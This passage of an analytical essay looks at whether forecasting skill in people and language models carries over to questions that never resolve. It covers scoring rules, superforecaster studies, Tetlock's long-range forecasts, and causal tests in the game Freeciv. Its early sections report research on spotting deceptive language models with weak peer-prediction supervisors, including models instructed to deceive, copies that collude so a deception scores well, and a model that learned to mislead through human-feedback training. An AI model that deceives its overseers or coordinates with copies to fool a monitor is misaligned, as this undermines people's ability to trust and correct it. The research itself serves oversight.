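For example, if reading an answer raises the other answer's probability from 2 to 8 percent, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 2 to 1 percent, the score is −0.69. Nobody has to know the right answer to compute the score. An informative answer should help predict other answers, including wrong ones, because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

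In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, making it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

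This is an impressive result for such a weak supervisor, but the experiment favoured the method. The answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one had instructions to deceive. The training could therefore draw on plenty of honest answers, and it restored knowledge that the model already had. The same training did not change an ordinary Llama much.

### Do the scores identify correct answers?

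Qiu and colleagues also checked how well the scores tracked correctness, using questions with known answers and models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares peer prediction with direct grading, where 1 would be a perfect correlation with correctness:

| Size of the expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
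| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| About 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong answer tend to be low, so the comparison between peer prediction and direct grading matters more than the size of either correlation. Peer prediction did better than direct grading with tiny experts but worse with larger ones. With the largest expert, peer prediction scored wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

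The researchers think weak experts do better because they depend more on what they read. A capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so reading another model's answer adds little. A misleading answer does more damage to a weak expert's predictions, so it gets a worse score. In their main tests, peer prediction could still tell honest models from deceptive ones when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Direct graders did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

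The pattern isn't reliable enough to choose an expert by size alone. When Qwen2.5-7B gave one honest and one deceptive answer, the honest one scored higher 80 percent of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 77 percent with a 1.5-billion one, 44 percent (below chance) with a 3-billion one, and 74 percent with a 7-billion one.

The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method may therefore work poorly on policy questions, which are more like history than mathematics.

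### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of a language model tend to make the same mistakes because they have had the same training, whereas people on a panel have at least read different things and had different careers.

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 80 percent of its rollouts, and the reward is one point for matching another rollout. A wrong answer earns 0.8 on average and a right one earns 0.2, so GRPO will make the wrong answer more common until the model gives it every time. On questions that the model usually gets right, the same reward makes the right answer more common.

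More sophisticated scoring doesn't fix this. If answers to unrelated questions match 50 percent of the time, the wrong answer still scores 0.3 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, and the right one scores −0.3. Under Bayesian truth serum, if the copies correctly predict that 80 percent of them will give the wrong answer, neither answer is more common than predicted, so both get an information score of zero.

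Copies of a model can also coordinate without communicating, because the same training can lead them to the same shortcut, such as calling every mortgage rule high-risk. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team so that friends can't agree on their answers, but that doesn't prevent this kind of coordination.

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several copies of a model deceive. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored better when half of the copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three out of four were. The paper's proofs don't cover collusion.

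Using different models is the obvious remedy. The researchers repeated the test with models from three companies, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and peer prediction still distinguished the honest ones from the deceptive ones. It also worked on a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback rather than from the researchers' instructions.

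They also prove that honesty is close to the best strategy for models with different background beliefs, provided that there are enough models and their beliefs are independent draws from the same population. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and neither reading another answer nor switching to another model's beliefs can change a probability by more than a factor of 2.7. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that lying gains no more than 0.1 points. The method may work with far fewer, as it did in the experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Copies of one model wouldn't meet the proof's conditions, however many there were, because their beliefs aren't independent.

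In most of these tests, some models lie and others answer honestly, which exposes the lie. A mistake that all the models share is harder to catch because no answer contradicts it. Mixing models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they were trained on much of the same text.

Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. Those questions should come from the same subject as the unanswered questions, since an expert chosen on mathematics could fail badly on general knowledge. For policy questions, resolved forecasts are a natural source of known answers. The most useful would be forecasts that every model got confidently wrong, because they directly test whether the reward favours a shared mistake.

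## Do good human forecasters judge better on questions that never resolve?

When nobody can grade an answer, people can still check the record of whoever gave it. A government that wants to know whether a banking rule it dropped would have backfired could ask the analysts with the best forecasting records, on the assumption that people who judge elections and ceasefires well will judge this well too. Reciprocal scoring relies on a similar assumption when it uses a panel of proven forecasters as the standard. How safe this assumption is depends partly on why the question can't be scored.

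### Why some questions escape scoring

Some events are too far off for forecasters to get feedback in time to learn from it. A good forecaster can still look up how often such events have happened and work out how a small yearly risk adds up over decades, but the yearly risk may change. Open Philanthropy points out that a government agency may also stop measuring the relevant variable before the question is due to resolve.

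Other questions depend on a condition that is never met, like the one about how long a ceasefire would last if it began in 2025. Answering such a question takes much the same skill as answering an ordinary one, and researchers can test that skill on questions whose conditions are met. But those cases may be unusual. Ceasefires probably begin when both sides want one, so a forecaster could have a good record on ceasefires that happened and still misjudge one that neither side wanted.

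Causal questions can't be settled even when the condition is met, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The problem is the same as with mask mandates, since a weak economy might help them win and then stay weak. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections, and the winner has no effect on it:

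| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

A perfect forecaster would give a 53 percent chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and 33 percent if they lose. Both forecasts would score well, but anyone who treated the gap between them as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong by 20 points. Counterfactual questions about the past, such as the one about the banking rule, have the same problem.

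Finally, some questions are evaluative, such as whether a policy is wise. Forecasting can contribute the likely consequences, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose the embassy that evacuates above a certain risk faces a 15 percent chance of attack. If its staff think that staying through an attack would be nine times as bad as evacuating when no attack comes, the threshold is 10 percent and they should go. If they think it would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent and they should stay. A scoring rule can grade the 15 percent forecast, but no outcome will show whether nine or four was right.

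### What a track record would have to show

A forecasting record is a valid guide to answers that nobody can check only if the skill behind it is stable over time. Otherwise, the record may just be luck. The skill must also carry over to other subjects. And where some questions of the relevant kind can be checked, people with the skill must do better on them.

It is tempting to skip that last test and link the two skills through something in between. Suppose forecasting accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with logical consistency, and logical consistency has a correlation of 0.6 with good policy judgment. If the two correlations are a and b, the lowest possible correlation between forecasting accuracy and policy judgment is

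ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

Good forecasters could still be slightly worse than average at policy. If the correlations a and b are equal, both have to be above about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between forecasting skill and policy skill, and correlations in this research are rarely that high.

### Is the skill stable and general?

The IARPA tournaments provide fairly good evidence that forecasting skill is stable. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) point out in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that people selected for lucky results should fall back towards the average, but superforecasters became more accurate. Luck can't explain this improvement, but working with other strong forecasters might, because the organisers put superforecasters in elite teams when they selected them.

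The skill also covers many subjects, since the questions ranged too widely for anyone to be an expert in all of them. But according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the questions were all about events a few weeks to several months away, and all had answers that the organisers could check.

Mellers and colleagues gave two surveys to superforecasters, regular tournament forecasters and undergraduates to test whether superforecasters were also better at other tasks. In one task, participants put numbers on phrases such as "almost certain" in an imaginary intelligence report, and gave the lowest and highest numbers each phrase could plausibly mean. The researchers counted a narrow range as a sign of consistency.

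The second survey also had problems in updating a probability. In one, 10 of every 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, as do 40 of the others. A person who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20 percent, chance of having HIV. These are some of the results:

| | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the HIV problem | 78% | 49% | 44% |
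| Solved a similar one about breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved one about cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Average range for "almost certain", in percentage points | 20 | 32 | 39 |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. But those who got a probability problem wrong were generally about as far off as the others who did. This suggests that superforecasters did better because more of them knew the right method, rather than because they had better instincts. The regular forecasters in the study had worked alone, without training in probability, so the gap may reflect education and practice as much as a general talent for judgment.

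Individuals' scores on the different skills were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 on average. A combined score was better at identifying superforecasters, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 in the two surveys. Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgment may be more unified than people had thought. That may be right, but none of the tasks involved judging a policy.

An organisation can at least check consistency without waiting for an outcome. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 doctors estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, without knowing that five appeared twice. In 13 percent of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, so at least one must have been badly off. The same check would work on analysts assessing dropped banking rules, although an analyst who made the same mistake twice would pass.

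### Forecasts over 25 years

The best direct evidence about long-range forecasting comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022, reported in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the likelihood of 40 possible changes to national borders over the same periods. Tetlock compared specialists in the subject with highly educated people who hadn't specialised in it.

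On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 over the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the others. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, while the others were wrong 45 percent of the time, so the specialists' advantage didn't come just from predicting proliferation more often. On borders, there was no real difference between the groups, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy also declined about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

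Tetlock and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has equally reliable principles for predicting when a country will break up. If they are right, expertise helps with distant questions only in subjects whose underlying causes are well understood and lasting.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, only four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, using a scale with no options between 0 and 10 percent, and 65 percent of all their answers were zero. In the nuclear set, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the specialists' advantage, but they calculated it by treating 126 combinations of country and period as independent. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test settled several of these at once and came weeks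 after India's, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value implies.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that this favours the view that long-range forecasting is possible. The specialists kept their advantage even when the comparison covered only the countries that did go nuclear, and also when the researchers assumed that Iran had got the bomb before 2022. The researchers use these results to answer the objection that anyone who read the news knew Sweden wasn't about to build a bomb.

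It did not survive a nuclear war. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers:

| Period | Specialists in proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No war had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the periods that had ended. If one had broken out by 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The absence of war is also weak evidence that the specialists' lower estimates were right, because even with a 5 percent risk every year, the chance of 25 years without a war would have been 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent.

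The groups agree about the periods that are still open, so knowing who forecasts better makes no difference there. The agreement may be partly accidental. If the risk stays constant, 5 percent over ten years adds up to about 40 percent over a century, which is what the specialists said. The others' 13 percent over ten years would add up to as much as 75 percent, or less if a few very worried people raised the average. They said 42 percent, so they may not have worked out what their ten-year estimate implied for the century.

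### Replaying history

Counterfactual questions can't be resolved by waiting, even for 25 years. IARPA studied these in FOCUS, its research programme on counterfactual forecasting. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the example of a review after an intelligence failure, which might conclude that analysts would have been right if they had double-checked their assumptions. Organisations base their lessons on claims like this, though nobody can test them by rerunning the past.

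An experimenter can return a simulated world to a saved point, change one decision, and run it again. Suppose a bank run follows in 30 of 100 replays with a new rule and in 20 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. With 1,000 replays of each kind, the standard error falls to about 2. Replaying therefore shows what would have happened under the other decision, and averaging over many replays removes most of the luck that affects a single outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the same idea to test AI systems on a strategy game.

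In FOCUS, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA claims that the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary includes no accuracy figures. In one competition of this kind, Widmer (2021) found that combining several judgments from each team member worked better than weighting members by their performance, which is a slight reason not to rely too heavily on finding the best people.

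To test transfer, researchers would have to check whether the people with the most accurate forecasting records on real events were also the best at counterfactuals in the simulation. Even a strong result might not apply to something like a banking system, which lacks the fixed rules that people can learn by playing a simulation.

### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to test whether accurate short-range forecasters hold particular views about threats to humanity. If they did, their views might deserve more weight. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

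Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, though the experts had given human extinction by 2100 a much higher chance. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

A real relationship might not have shown up for several reasons. Nearly everyone in the tournament was good, so skill varied little. The public sample scored far worse, but the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of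 0.3 would appear as 0.15, so the tournament could easily have missed it.

Even a clear correlation between forecasting accuracy and beliefs about extinction wouldn't have shown that the accurate forecasters were right. Accurate forecasters might also be better judges of the long run even if there were no correlation, because they could disagree among themselves, and their average could then match everyone else's.

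The results also depended heavily on the subject. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts assigned them 24.6 percent. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but superforecasters were closer. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI risk could reasonably consider only the AI questions, which favour the experts, but these are weak evidence because there are only four and one surprise about how fast AI was improving could have decided them all.

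### Where the record stops

| Kind of question | Closest evidence that can be checked | What still has to be assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Distant events | Forecasts over 25 years on two subjects | The same knowledge will matter for the next 50 or 100 years |
| Conditionals whose condition fails | Conditionals whose condition is met | The unmet conditions would have been about as predictable |
| Causal and counterfactual claims | Simulated worlds | Skill in a world with fixed rules carries over to the real one |
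| Evaluative questions | Forecasts of a policy's consequences | The forecaster weighs those consequences well |

The assumption that good forecasters also judge better on unresolved questions is easiest to defend for distant events. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good forecasting record no weight requires certainty that something will make it uninformative, and few people should be that certain. Their argument is strongest for factual questions in a subject where the forecaster earned the record. It doesn't help with evaluative questions, because a record of accurate probabilities contains no information about the forecaster's priorities.

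Real policy questions usually mix these kinds and are vague. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament organisers write questions to be clear and measurable, which removes much of the mess that decision-makers face. Good judgment includes working out what to ask, a skill that forecasters don't have to show when they receive a finished question.

One way to rely less on general track records is to look for near-term questions that bear directly on the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This method can work even if forecasting skill doesn't carry over from one subject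 to another, but both sides must be right about what the near-term answers would imply and must change their minds as much as they said they would.

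## Does forecasting skill in language models extend to other kinds of judgment?

To see whether forecasting training affects other kinds of judgment, researchers can test a language model on another task, train it on forecasting questions alone, and then test it again. This is close to an experiment that can't be done on people, which is to remove a superforecaster's training and see which other abilities disappear with it.

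### What else improves after training

Chandak and colleagues measured the calibration of OpenForecaster-8B, without giving it articles to consult, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two exams that cover many subjects. Training on forecasts improved the model's calibration on these benchmarks. The researchers suggest using the improved calibration to reduce made-up answers. For example, the model could say "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10 percent.

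Calibration can improve without any improvement in judgment. A model that gets 20 percent of its answers right can become perfectly calibrated by assigning 20 percent confidence to each one, without getting any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles this. The question was which country would face a new 25 percent American tariff by 30 July 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model said South Korea with 85 percent confidence. Partway through training, it said South Korea with 60 percent, and later China with 30 percent. All three answers were wrong, but its score rose from −0.72 to −0.09.

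In a more encouraging example, the question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about exchange visitors. Before training, the model gave a 95 percent chance to Kristi Noem, whose dispute with Harvard filled the articles it had read. After training, it picked out the mention of the Secretary of State in the question's background and gave a 70 percent chance to Marco Rubio, the correct answer. It also wrongly stated that Rubio had been Secretary of State in 2024.

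Chandak and colleagues also ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on questions with deadlines up to 2028. They used both the arbitrage measure and a frequentist measure, which roughly estimates how much random noise would explain the inconsistency. Lower scores on both mean more consistent forecasts.

| Check | Arbitrage, before and after training | Change | Change on the frequentist measure |
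|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, and both together | 0.016 → 0.004 | −78% | −59% |
| The same question reworded | 0.030 → 0.015 | −50% | −27% |
| An event and its opposite | 0.043 → 0.029 | −32% | −11% |
| A, B given A, and both together | 0.039 → 0.030 | −23% | −3% |
| The same with three events | 0.036 → 0.032 | −13% | 0% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.031 → 0.017 | −44% | −19% |

Consistency improved a lot overall, but it improved least on the two checks that tracked accuracy best when Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters. The improvement was larger on another check on conditional forecasts, which tests whether forecasts with and without some new fact average out to the original forecast. On that check, the arbitrage measure fell by 64 percent. These results don't show that the forecasts for 2028 are accurate, since a model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

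The same paper gives a reason to doubt that training carries over very far. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of questions and tested them on open-ended ones, using a Brier score on which higher is better. The untrained model scored −0.009. Training on open-ended questions raised this to 0.086, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. If practice on one question format barely helps with another, forecasting practice may not help much with policy advice.

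### Decisions and research

Better forecasts lead to better decisions when it is already clear how to act on them. If an embassy has worked out that it should evacuate when the risk of attack exceeds 10 percent, a more accurate probability will, on average, help it make fewer mistakes. But someone still has to think of the options and decide how bad each outcome would be, and forecasting benchmarks don't test that. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines models' predictions with forecasts from other sources, states that its improvements concern accuracy, "not downstream decision quality".

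People who work with forecasts doubt that accuracy is enough to make them useful. De Neufville writes in *Telling the Future* that decision-makers don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome, and that they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whose clients are decision-makers, argues that speed and accuracy won't by themselves make forecasts useful to those clients. A trial could test this by having officials make the same decisions with and without a model's forecasts, and having experts grade the choices without knowing which ones were made with forecasts.

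Research evaluation is another possible use. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a field's papers up to a certain date and had them propose up to five ideas. A second model then judged whether later papers had pursued those ideas. Over 624 rounds covering 52 topics, the small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1. But Qwen2.5's ideas were rated broader in a separate assessment made without knowledge of the outcomes, and broad ideas are easier to match. The test also measures how well models predict what researchers will find interesting, which may differ from what is worth doing. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests something closer to judging merit, because an experiment's result doesn't depend on fashion.

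### Conditional forecasts

When asked how likely a ceasefire is to last if it begins, a model may instead give the probability that it will both begin and last.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The account gives no figures, and much better models have come out since. The experts interviewed thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, but expected them to improve gradually. They were preparing a new test.

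*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) provides a little more evidence. It tested many prompts on several models, and only one had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. That prompt, which was written by a superforecaster and used conditional odds, made the forecasts worse. This may show only that the prompt was hard to follow.

Even when a model understands the question, its forecasts may be too noisy to compare two policies. On 200 difficult questions, Liptay and colleagues found that repeated forecasts by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If forecasts with and without a policy were equally noisy, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is larger than the effect of many policies. Averaging several runs would reduce this. FutureSearch's *Forecast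 Conditional Scenarios* describes how the company's system forecasts both scenarios together to keep them consistent. That should also reduce the noise, but both forecasts could still share a mistake.

### Finding out what a change would do

A perfect conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. In the earlier election example, a bad economy was 20 points more likely after a Democratic win only because a weak economy helped the Democrats win and then stayed weak. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

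The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten suggested splitting the forecast by the third factor, the state of the economy before the election. If the economy is weak before the election, the chance of a bad economy afterwards is 70 percent whoever wins. If it is strong, the chance is 20 percent whoever wins. Since the two situations are equally common, the average is 45 percent for either winner, and the false effect disappears.

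Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. At least one company already does something like this, though no studies show how well it works. The method will fail if the model leaves out an important factor. It can also fail if the model includes a factor the election itself changes, such as later business confidence, because holding that factor fixed hides part of the election's effect.

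The Forecasting Research Institute checks causal forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. In Lee and colleagues' ForecastBench-Sim, a model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will be true 30 to 210 turns later. To create a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue.

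Nine models each forecast the game with and without information about the change. On average, the information brought every model's forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

This is promising, but a model could get the same benefit by hedging. Suppose it gives an event a 90 percent chance, and the change lowers the true chance to 60 percent. If the model lowers its forecast to 70 percent out of caution, without knowing what the change will do, its expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25.

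A control test with Claude Opus 4.5 showed that the wording alone didn't cause the worse score. The model scored 0.169 normally and 0.165 when given a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, which is worse than answering 50 percent to every question. The model therefore reacted to the change, but this doesn't show that it understood the effects.

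Scoring each forecast separately can also favor a model that gets the effect of a change wrong. Suppose a change raises the chance of a war from 30 to 45 percent. One model forecasts 50 and 65 percent, and another forecasts 37 percent both times. The second has much smaller errors, but only the first gets the 15-point effect right. A better test would replay each version of the game many times to estimate the effect, then compare it with the difference between the model's two forecasts. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring against repeated replays in future work and describe their causal results so far as a demonstration.

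The game is also much simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and opponents that don't adapt as people do. Astral Codex Ten argues that the game could still be informative because the drop in performance from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both settings, but nobody has tested that assumption.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment for long-range questions as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and then having it forecast what came next. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1980 could forecast the following 25 years, and researchers could score it immediately. Even if researchers kept out all later knowledge, the model would have less training text than a current one, so a poor score might reflect that shortage instead of the difficulty of long-range forecasting. Many of its answers would also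 depend on a few events, such as the Soviet collapse, so researchers would need models with several different cutoffs.

Without such a test, people compare forecasters with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares forecasts of whether Americans will catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7 percent, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. They may all be right, but they could also have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. FutureSearch's system noted that the United States doesn't routinely track colds across the population, so the question may be hard to settle even in 2040.

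Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models did worse on some longer-range forecasts. They had about 30 models forecast quantities by giving five points on a probability distribution, from low to high. Their score is equivalent to the Brier score summed over every possible threshold. On questions about the strategy game Freeciv, the correlation between general benchmark results and forecast accuracy was 0.67 at 30 turns ahead. At 210 turns it was −0.42, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02.

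To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When cases grew linearly before the same kind of fall, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. The more capable models had identified the exponential growth and extrapolated it too far.

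The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen those cases because the trend broke. The measles data are a fairer test because the researchers used every American season from 1928 to 1962 that had adequate records. There, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this problem. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a day, and two models both give a 60 percent chance that the number will be higher in six months. The first gives a 10 percent chance of more than 5,000 cases a day, and the second gives a 10 percent chance of more than 500,000. If the number falls to 200, both get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question. But the penalty for setting the upper estimate too high is a tenth of the error, which is 480 for the first model and 49,980 for the second.

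Telling the models what they were forecasting solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, even though they could identify the inflation crises when asked. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. The models in the study are no longer the most capable, so newer ones may not have this problem.

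### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. The article counts this forecast as another underestimate.

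Some experts think these failures were a single piece of bad luck. Suppose forecasters give each of ten AI milestones a 5 percent chance, and AI reaches all ten. If the milestones were independent and the forecasts were right, this would be almost impossible. But if all ten depended on whether AI improved unusually fast, there was a 5 percent chance of reaching them all, and even good forecasters will sometimes be that unlucky.

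Other experts suspect that the usual forecasting method doesn't work for AI progress. Good forecasters typically start with how often something has happened before and make small adjustments. Reasoning from a big idea is usually less accurate, but for AI, reasoning from scaling laws may have been more accurate. Scaling laws describe how models improve regularly as developers use more computing power and data.

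Repeated misses are some evidence for the second explanation, because forecasters could update on the latest progress each year. If they had given a 20 percent chance of progress as fast as what followed in each of four years, and the years were independent, the chance of four such surprises would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But the years probably weren't independent, since the same investment boom affected all of them. Lists of failures are also misleading if they leave out the times when forecasters correctly expected AI to fall short. A fairer test would choose a set of AI questions every January and publish the scores for all of them.

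The dispute matters for other long-range questions too, because AI could change the answers. FutureSearch's system rated halving the rate of colds as an extremely demanding goal unless AI transforms the pace of progress. Telling a model to assume that AI will improve quickly doesn't solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the model would raise its estimates on every question about AI without working out what else would follow.

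### Is it research or judgment?

Even on ordinary questions, a model's forecasting record may be poor evidence of its judgment. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues in Telling the Future that judgment matters less to forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but a model can do the analysis and base almost every part of its forecast on historical frequencies. If he is right, models could become excellent forecasters without being especially good at weighing evidence. Their records would then be a weak reason to trust them on questions where everyone has the facts but disagrees about what they mean.

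Liptay and colleagues tested how much of a model's accuracy comes from research. Four models forecast the same set of more than 1,400 questions, first by searching a frozen archive and then from identical research summaries. These are their Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
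| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when both had the same evidence. Someone who chose a model by its overall record would therefore have picked the wrong one for a task that involved only weighing evidence. (Technical failures meant that Grok answered only 1,300 questions when it did its own research.)

One reply to de Neufville is that research requires judgment too, because a forecaster has to know which precedents are relevant, which sources to doubt and when to stop looking. Opus may have done better research because it had a better idea of what mattered. In *AlphaBet*'s evidence-swap test, by contrast, training improved the use of evidence more than the search for it, so the relative importance of the two probably varies between models.

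Models can also find the right evidence and misread it. Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them. The most common were misjudging leaders' incentives and misjudging whether leaders would do what they had said. For example, Opus gave a 72 percent chance that a Nigerian university union would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week, largely because its president had said there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The strike didn't happen. A more accurate system that Liptay and colleagues built had given it a 30 percent chance, partly because talks were making progress.

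To separate research skill from judgment, an experiment could have several models and superforecasters research the same few hundred questions in a frozen archive, then forecast from every participant's notes, including their own. Participants whose notes led to better forecasts, no matter who used them, would be good at research, while those who forecast better whichever notes they used would be good at weighing evidence. A second round could limit everyone to reading ten pages per question, which would remove the advantage of reading quickly and show who knows what to look for.

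The same models could then forecast the effects of changes in replayed Freeciv games, where they all get the same report and can't search for more information. If the models that were best at weighing evidence also predicted those effects best, that would be a reason to prefer them on questions like whether the abandoned banking rule would have backfired. Otherwise, even a forecasting record that controlled for research would be a poor guide to causal judgment.
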